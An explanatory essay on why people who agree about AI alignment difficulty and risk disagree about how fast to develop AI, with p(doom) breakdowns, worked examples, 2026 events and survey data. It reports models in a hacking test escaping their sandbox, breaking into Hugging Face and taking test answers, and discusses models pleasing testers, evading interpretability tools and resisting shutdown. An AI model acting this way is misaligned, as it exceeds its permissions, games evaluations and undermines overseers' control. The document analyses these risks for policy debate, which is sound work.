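# Why people who agree on how hard AI alignment is disagree on how fast to build AI

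## Alignment difficulty, risk estimates and what people mean by slowing down

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee and when nobody is checking. Developers' current methods for this work imperfectly. If alignment failed in a system much more capable than people, humans could permanently lose control of it. Some researchers think this is unlikely, while others think it is close to certain if development continues as it is.

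People also disagree about how fast to build AI. The most capable systems are trained by a few companies known as frontier developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with Chinese companies some months behind. The term also covers any state projects of this kind. In the summer of 2026, many employees of frontier developers asked for the means to slow AI development, and in September several of the companies' chief executives called for an actual slowdown.

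People's views on how fast to build AI often don't follow from their views on its risks. Two people can give the same odds that advanced AI will escape human control, yet one will want development slowed while the other wants it to continue or speed up. Some of this disagreement is real, but some is verbal, because "risk" and "slowing down" each cover several different things.

### How hard the problem is

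Alignment difficulty means how much work and time it would take to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it informally as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this spectrum into a scale based on which technique would be enough to align the system.

At level 1 ordinary training is enough, because systems pick up the common-sense meaning of what people ask of them. At level 2 developers also need human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. At level 3 human ratings are too sparse, so developers have to supplement them with AI-generated feedback.

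Above that, good behaviour in ordinary tests stops being good evidence, because a system that understands its situation may have learned to please its testers rather than to pursue the goal they had in mind. Levels 4 and 5 therefore call for AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems, and level 6 calls for tools that read a model's internal workings. At level 7, models defeat even those tools, and researchers have to learn from dangerous experiments on systems they can still contain. At level 8, problems appear too suddenly for experiments, so researchers need the theory first. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the method behind all current frontier systems, and at level 10 no method works. The essay tentatively places big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

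A footnote in the essay adds that this scale measures technical difficulty, and that getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely is a broader problem. The difference can be large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has said that developers would be able to cope if all they had to do was train away easily detected bad behaviour. One critic accepted that assumption about difficulty but disagreed about how companies would act, because a company that fears losing to a competitor may skip safety work that is easy but takes time. This critic would put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at roughly 10% even if alignment proved easy and the methods carried over to systems far beyond human ability.

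### What a p(doom) figure contains

People usually state the overall danger as a "p(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The term seems to come from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of AI risk, and it spread widely in 2023. People who use it differ on which outcomes count as doom, and even more on what they assume when they give the number.

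Humanity could survive AI in four ways. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that leave people safe, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals don't. Alignment difficulty mostly affects the last two. A p(doom) estimate depends on all four, so it includes a forecast of politics and of how companies will behave.

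*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) shows how much a forecast of other people's efforts can change a risk estimate. In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on the problem, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Greenblatt tentatively estimates the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A and about 45% under Plan D. Both estimates rest on the same view of how hard alignment is, so the more than sixfold difference comes from what other people do.

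So a bare p(doom) can answer at least three questions:

- How likely is catastrophe on the course the world is actually on, counting the reactions one expects along the way?
- How likely is it if someone builds very advanced AI by present methods, mainly by scaling up language models?
- How likely is it if nobody changes anything?

Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% if nobody changes anything, but thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will step in, and that this would lower the risk to 20%. Their overall estimate is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. They could honestly quote either 60% or 32%, and a listener would think the two figures came from people who disagreed. The question about present methods gives a third figure, because it excludes every future in which nobody builds such a system or someone builds it another way.

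An online exchange in July 2026 shows people running into this problem. The opening post criticised the common habit of setting, say, a 10% chance of extinction against a 30% chance of utopia and concluding that AI is good on balance. That is like defending a 200-mile-an-hour drive to a new job by weighing the odds of a crash against how good the job might be, when the driver could go at a normal speed instead. The writer partly blamed the phrase p(doom), which makes it sound as if AI came with one fixed chance of disaster, no matter how it is developed.

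A commenter replied that their own p(doom) already depended heavily on predictions about how people would act, mainly the leaders of AI companies, and that they expected changes of course as new evidence came in. They also doubted that a normal speed was possible, since attempts at a pause could leave the technology to a less responsible organisation. In their view, unusually thoughtful policy might halve the risk, but the result would still be something like reckless driving. Another commenter thought that even "advanced AI from scaling up language models" was too vague a condition to be useful without a lot more detail.

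Someone whose p(doom) is low because they expect people to react in time may be counting on a slowdown. If so, their estimate isn't an argument against slowing down, because it would be higher if they expected no slowdown.

### The events of 2026

Much of the current argument about speed is a response to a few months of 2026. It began with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, saw a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, though people still chose most of the problems. It also reported that on a standard exercise, making a small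 training program run faster, Claude models had gone from a threefold speedup to about fiftyfold in eleven months. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement, by which it meant a system designing and developing its successor entirely on its own, had not arrived. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. The two statements are compatible because Amodei was using the term for AI's growing share of the development work. Fortune (2026) reported similarly partial automation at OpenAI. Experiments per researcher hit a record in mid-August, but a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Anyone who promises to slow down "when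 recursive self-improvement begins" has to say which meaning they intend.

The second development was a security breach, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

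The incident is mixed evidence about alignment difficulty. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and had left its usual safeguards off, so the models were not running as they would in a released product. But nobody had told them to attack an outside company. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. It looks as if only some of their values carried over to the new situation, which is a worse sign than if they had had no training on the point.

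A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

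Because the request was modest, people could sign it for quite different reasons. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary, collects their statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft for a danger that some experts put above 90%. By a rough count on the first evening, the signatories made up only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, though senior people were well represented.

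The executives went further in September. On the 6th, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Amodei's essay came out the following weekend, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with its call to slow down.

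### Positions on speed

"Slow down" has meant several things in these episodes. The main positions are these:

| Position | What it asks for | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | More capable systems sooner than the present course would bring them | Nobody's |
| Keep the current speed | No deliberate change; competition sets the rate | Nobody's |
| Pace | Capabilities advance more slowly than is possible, without a halt | One developer can start; slowing the whole field takes rivals or governments |
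| Slow if others do (conditional slowdown) | A developer or country slows only if named rivals verifiably slow too | The rivals', plus a way to check on them |
| Stop alone (the full form of a unilateral slowdown) | One developer or country halts, whatever the others do | Nobody's |
| Coordinated pause | All leading developers halt training of more capable systems, for a time or until a condition is met | Several companies' and several governments' |

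The table runs only roughly from fast to slow because the positions differ both in how much to slow and in who has to act together. One person can hold several of these positions at once, as Anthropic's June piece shows. It describes a pause by one company as possible immediately but of little use, since it would mainly change who leads. It describes a coordinated pause as worth preparing, provided the parties settle what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. It also says Anthropic would expect to slow down if others at the frontier verifiably did.

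"Keep the current speed" is ambiguous. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, leaving the companies alone means going faster every month, and holding the rate of progress steady would already be a form of pacing. Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and expects progress to still seem fast. Proposals for coordinated slowdowns vary just as widely. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040, while others want a global shutdown lasting decades.

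The simple expectation is that the harder someone thinks alignment is, the more slowly they will want to build AI. At level 2, the remaining work is modest, and there may be time to do it at the current pace. At level 8, researchers need a theory that nobody has, so capabilities work would have to wait for it, perhaps for decades. At level 10, waiting doesn't help, and the only safe choice is never to build the system. *Ten Levels* similarly argues that proof that alignment is very hard should make people more willing to stop altogether, while if alignment is easy, effort should shift towards dealing with misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics.

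The September statements already fit this expectation imperfectly. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones in the extra time, not because alignment looked easy. Pachocki regards alignment as unsolved and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become commonplace, but he also sees a serious argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against other AI.

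## Why a risk estimate alone does not fix the best speed

The best speed for AI development depends on how much slowing down would change the risk. This is different from the size of the risk, which depends partly on how difficult alignment is. With extra time, a large risk might shrink quickly, barely change or even grow, so a harder alignment problem doesn't necessarily call for slower development.

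In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even if the risk of death from superintelligence started at 99%, what matters, roughly, "is how fast it falls."

### Adding up the losses

Slowing AI down affects more than misalignment. For a given speed s, the total expected loss is roughly

L(s) = M(s) + U(s) + P(s) + D(s)

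M is the loss from misaligned AI, and U is the loss from misuse, such as engineered pandemics. P is the loss from power concentration, where a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. D is the loss from delay, which includes the deaths and disasters that safe advanced AI would have prevented if it had come sooner. Adding these up requires a common scale, such as percentage points of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. People who disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be will get different totals from the same forecasts.

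The misalignment term takes one more step, because some developers are more careful than others. It is an average over who might build the system first:

M(s) = the sum, over all developers, of (chance of being first at speed s) × (risk if that developer is first at speed s)

A p(doom) estimate covers at most the first three terms, and only at one speed. People need to compare the whole sum at both speeds to choose between them.

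Slowing down can also reduce some risks while increasing others. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown could give societies time to build checks on AI-driven power. But he worries that any international authority strong enough to hold back both the United States and China could be abused, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar trade-off in *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary on the *AI 2040* plan. As the delay gets longer, the risk from AI falls, while risks that AI could have removed, such as nuclear war and pandemics, build up until the two "meet in the middle". The time to stop waiting is when another year would increase the other risks by as much as it reduces the risk from AI, even if the two totals aren't equal.

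### Ana and Ben

Suppose there are two developers, one careful and one careless. Ana and Ben agree that if the careful developer builds the system first at the current speed, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. They agree that a year's slowdown would cut this to 15%, and that the careless rival, who won't slow down, carries a 30% risk. They also agree that the careful developer currently has a 70% chance of being first. Both therefore put the present risk at

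0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% = 23%

They disagree only about what the slowdown does to the race. Ana thinks the careful developer has a comfortable lead and would keep its 70% chance. Ben thinks the rival would probably overtake, leaving the careful developer a 30% chance. After the slowdown, their estimates are:

- Ana: 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 30% = 19.5%
- Ben: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%

So Ana wants the slowdown and Ben opposes it, although they started with the same p(doom) and the same view of how hard alignment is. The slowdown breaks even when the careful developer's chance, p, makes 15% × p + 30% × (1 − p) equal to the present 23%, which gives p = 7/15, or about 47%. Anyone who thinks that chance would be higher should side with Ana, as long as misalignment is all they are counting.

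The slowdown can lower risk in one way and raise it in another. The reduction is the chance that the careful developer is still first, multiplied by the risk that the extra year removes. This is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points, for Ana and 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, for Ben. The increase is the chance of being first that passes to the rival, multiplied by how much more dangerous the rival is than the careful developer would be without the slowdown. Ana thinks no chance passes to the rival, so her increase is zero. Ben thinks 40 percentage points pass to a rival who is 10 points more dangerous, which adds 4 points. He therefore expects the slowdown to raise risk by 2.5 points overall.

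This calculation does not depend on the overall level of risk. If every risk in the example were 40 points higher, a slowdown would lower the careful developer's risk from 60% to 55%, and the rival's would be 70%. Ana and Ben would both put the present risk at 63%. Ana would still expect a slowdown to lower it by 3.5 points, Ben would still expect a slowdown to raise it by 2.5, and the break-even chance would still be about 47%.

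Ana could also keep all her figures on misalignment and still oppose the slowdown. Suppose she came to think stopping the rival from overtaking would require a new government authority with sweeping powers, and that this would add 4 points of loss from power concentration. The slowdown would then make things worse by half a point overall.

### What the extra time achieves

So far the extra year has removed 5 points of the careful developer's risk. Changing that figure can matter as much as changing the odds of the race:

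| Points the year removes from the careful developer's risk | Total risk after the slowdown, Ana | Total risk after the slowdown, Ben | Break-even chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 27% | 70% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 26.4% | 58% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 25.5% | 47% |
| 10 | 16% | 24% | 35% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 28% |

Ben would favor the year's delay if it reduced the risk by more than about 13 points, even though he still expects the rival to overtake. Ana has no reason to want the delay if it doesn't reduce the risk.

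A one-year slowdown might not reduce the risk, for two opposite reasons. If alignment is trivially easy, the careful developer's risk is already close to zero. If alignment needs a theory that is decades away, a year of work barely changes the risk. So someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 95% could both see no point in a one-year slowdown, though the second person might well want a ban lasting decades. A short slowdown helps most if the problem is hard enough to need the extra work but easy enough for that work to make a difference.

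The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found a similar pattern when he modelled how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Waiting gives safety work time to lower the risk, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for two levels of initial risk:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 80% |
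|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

At the same initial risk of 20%, the best choice ranges from launching immediately to waiting more than two and a half years, depending on how quickly safety improves. Launching early makes more sense if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait is enough.

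The size of the risk does matter in this table, partly because Bostrom measures progress as a proportional cut in risk. Halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, while halving an 80% risk removes 40. The model counts only the interests of people alive today, which makes waiting look worse. These figures also treat the launch as a single decision, with no rival who might go first.

Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that researchers could have done little with the extra time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Both views are about how much a delay would reduce the risk, and someone could agree with them whether their present p(doom) was 10% or 60%.

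Good evidence on how much an extra year would reduce the risk is scarce, and most of the available figures are personal judgements. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that its company rushes. These cases differ in both time and the quality of the effort, and quality could account for most of the difference. Alexander also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, given how much companies currently spend on safety. He would raise that to 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with almost no dedicated safety effort, which is 30 points higher than his estimate for a small team inside a company,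 with little or no difference in speed between the two cases.

The best speed also depends on who does the alignment research. Carlsmith points out that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so they would need a very long time to solve a hard problem without AI help. AI systems could do much of the research faster. But a slowdown that relied on them would have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to fairly capable models, which a strict halt might not do.

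Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, think no one alive is clever enough to solve alignment. They want to use the time a ban would provide to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. On this view, a one-year slowdown achieves almost nothing, but a ban of several decades could prevent extinction.

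A month of delay may also be worth more at one stage of development than at another. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan, presented as a very rough draft, for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company keeps scaling until its AIs can automate both AI research and safety work, and only then stops and spends most of its lead. The reasoning is that researchers can get far more safety work done each month with such AIs. The company could lose control of its AIs before it reaches that point, and the plan accepts some of that risk.

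The roadmap also describes a case where Ana would be right about the race. If Chinese developers were advancing mainly by obtaining leaked American models and algorithms, an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States would then lose almost none of its lead by stopping early.

Subtracting a person's p(doom) with a pause from their p(doom) without one can give a misleading measure of the pause's effect, as Alexander explains. His p(doom) was 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and he now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a good one in time. If a pause removed all the risk, his estimate should fall to 12%. He lowers it by only a few points, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer anyway, where AI arrives later and with clearer warnings. Some of the difference between estimates with and without a pause would therefore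 exist even if the pause did nothing. He also suspects that a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

### When a high risk settles the matter

Many people would object that some risks are too high to run, whatever the alternatives. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a 10% chance of extinction "is unacceptable". They note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

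This is a strong argument that the present course is bad. But Ben also thinks a 23% risk is terrible, and he opposes the slowdown because he expects it to raise the risk to 25.5%. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending a halt that covers every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

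If a halt binds everyone, no rival can take over from those who stop, and the misalignment term drops to about zero for as long as the halt lasts. A halt that continues until alignment is solved removes nearly the whole risk, so its benefit is about as large as the risk itself. A high p(doom) is then a direct argument for stopping, although the other three terms still count. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and create some paths to authoritarianism, but they judge that racing ahead is worse.

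Carlsmith gives an example in which the same high risk can support either rushing or holding back. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor will rush whatever you do, you have a strong case for rushing too. If the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which only an enormous benefit would justify.

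The objection is stronger when catastrophe is almost certain whoever builds the system. Suppose the risk is 99% with the careful developer and 99.5% with the careless rival. Letting the rival overtake, as Ben fears, then adds only 0.5 points of risk, so there is little safety reason to race. Waiting is also easier to justify. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some other disaster ends civilisation. If the AI risk is 20%, that disaster would destroy an 80% chance of success, so a year of waiting has to reduce AI risk by about 0.8 points to be worthwhile. If the AI risk is 99%, the disaster would destroy only a 1% chance of success, so a reduction of 0.01 points is enough. This is one reason Carlsmith's rule about how fast the risk falls holds only "roughly".

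Stopping alone can also make sense if the first system doesn't decide everything, though the formula for M assumes it does. If both developers eventually build dangerous systems that could fail independently, a 20% risk from the careful developer and a 30% risk from its rival combine to 44%. If the careful developer stops, the total risk falls to 30%, even though the rival continues at full speed.

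Outside such cases, even a very high risk may not determine the best speed. The AI 2040 roadmap says that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan for a company with a short lead. It still recommends that the company go ahead in some situations where the risk is substantial, on the grounds that the dangers from outside the company would be greater. In the main version of Bostrom's model, "never launch" is the best choice only when the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress. With a 3% yearly discount on future years of life, it is the best choice when the risk is 50% or higher, again only if safety work makes no progress.

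A low risk estimate can settle more about the best speed than a high one, because a slowdown cannot remove more risk than there is. Carlsmith criticises people who favour restraint even when they put the risk at 1% or less, without asking how fast safety is improving. He calculates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of misalignment risk, depending on whether one counts threats to civilisation as a whole or the deaths of people alive now. He puts the risk of other existential catastrophes at about 0.1% a year and an individual's risk of death at about 0.75% a year. At those rates, removing a 1% risk completely would justify at most about ten years of delay if one counts threats to civilisation, and about sixteen months if one counts the deaths of people alive now.

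## What surveys show about risk estimates and preferred speed

Ana and Ben agree about the risk but disagree about speed, and surveys give a rough idea of how common this is. People who worry more about AI tend to want it built more slowly, but the link is loose, and at least a fifth of AI researchers seem to see a serious risk without wanting a slowdown. Few surveys have asked the same people about both risk and speed, so much of this has to be inferred by comparing the overall results for each question.

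### The largest survey of AI researchers

Most of the evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

Each respondent got one of three questions, picked at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or period they named:

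| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first. It should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. These estimates are rough impressions rather than worked-out forecasts, and a change of wording can double them.

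Respondents also estimated how AI would turn out for humanity in the long run, once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, was again 5%. About 58% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

In a separate question, respondents chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Overall, 35% chose slower progress (5% "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower"), 27% chose the current speed, and 39% chose faster progress (23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster").

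Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. If so, the careful developer in the earlier example keeps its 70% chance of being first, and even Ben would choose "slower". Fear of being overtaken therefore can't explain why about two-thirds of the researchers didn't choose it, unless they ignored the instruction. They may have thought the risk was small, doubted that extra time would help, or cared more about the benefits they would lose by waiting. Some may have thought, as Amodei did, that 2023 was too early. We also can't infer much from the 35% about support for one company or country slowing alone, which is much harder to favour.

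### How far the two answers overlap

Grace and colleagues do not report how respondents who gave high risk estimates answered the question about speed. Anyone could work this out from the public anonymised data, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* came with open code for analysing them. Nobody seems to have published the result.

The totals alone fit very different pictures. Here are the two extremes, counting a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome as a high risk:

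| | Answers match as closely as possible | Answers clash as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, wants slower progress | 35% | 0% |
| High risk, doesn't want slower progress | 3% | 38% |
| Lower risk, wants slower progress | 0% | 35% |
| Lower risk, doesn't want slower progress | 62% | 27% |

In the first case, risk estimates almost completely determine the preferred speed. In the second, everyone who wants slower progress is less worried than everyone in the high-risk group. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the totals.

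At least 23% of respondents saw a 5% or greater chance of an extremely bad outcome but didn't want slower progress, since 58% saw that much risk and only 35% wanted a slowdown. Some respondents read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of these, 57% rated this problem "harder" or "much harder" than other problems in AI. By the same subtraction, at least 22% thought alignment unusually hard but didn't want slower progress. These are minimums, so the real shares could be much larger. The minimums themselves could be off by a few points because different random groups answered some of the questions.

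It is harder to show that people who see a large risk want faster progress, because the 39% who wanted it could all be among the 42% who gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

Two other answers suggest why somemight accept the risk and not want a slowdown. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. And 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice as many as wanted slower progress, so at least a third wanted more safety research but not slower progress. That position is coherent if money and talent limit safety research more than time does.

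Even a full cross-tabulation would not show people's reasons. Two researchers who both put the risk at 20% and prefer the current speed might be persuaded by quite different arguments.

The survey has a later edition, from 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the 2024 results were coming soon, but they do not seem to have appeared since. The answers on speed are therefore three years old. Opinion in this field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

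### Beliefs that go with a preference for speed

A much smaller survey comes closer to linking the two opinions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon but not as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Among industry respondents, 36% chose the fastest option, while most safety researchers chose "eventually but not soon".

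Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation, thought researchers should worry about catastrophe, and wanted more caution.

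Field describes the link between when people want AGI and how serious they think the risk is as one of the strongest in the data. For example, agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 among people who wanted AGI soon, compared with 1.8 among people who never wanted it, though the second group probably had fewer than ten people. Preferred timing was almost unrelated to thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.09, not statistically significant).

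This supports the expectation that more worried people tend to want to go more slowly, but the relationship may be weak. Field's diagram of the clusters connects two beliefs when their correlation is above 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers. Many people were also exceptions. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, so at least roughly a quarter must have held both views. However, someone with a p(doom) of only 1% could agree that researchers should be concerned.

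None of the nine statements mentioned rivals, power concentration or the downsides of delay, so the clusters can't show whether beliefs about these separate people who agree about the risk. For example, a respondent who wanted AGI soon because a less careful country might otherwise build it first could not have given that reason.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. Many respondents were unfamiliar with its basic terms. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, a figure the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more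 capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

I'd expect that pattern even if knowledge changed nobody's mind, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the AI safety fellowship that supported the study. Field ran a small test of whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the readings were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the view that information alone would bring people into agreement.

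### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

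At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would narrow the gap of roughly 23 percentage points by only about 5%, or a little over one point. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more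 than theory. Participants gave these forecasts three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the figures don't reflect any effect that had on their views.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. For a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median estimate was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. They differed mostly on timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

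The Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports no question about preferred speed, but the expected timing of the danger is relevant to it. Someone who expects most of the danger centuries from now has little reason to slow AI down this decade, even if their estimate of the total risk is nearly as high as a worried person's. This difference can be invisible in a p(doom) estimate that doesn't include a date.

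### Who answers, and what the question leaves open

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part, but this probably didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and AI Impacts found the same 5% median among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. An appendix table shows a far bigger difference between these two groups, but its figures are hard to believe because they imply that almost nobody in the group between them gave an estimate above 10%.

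Other gaps in the sample matter more for questions about speed. People working in industry, whose employers set the pace of AI development, were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In 2024, two of the 12 people who explained why they declined said they wanted to avoid consequences such as publicity for slowing AI down. Twelve replies are weak evidence, but they show how opinions about speed could affect who answers.

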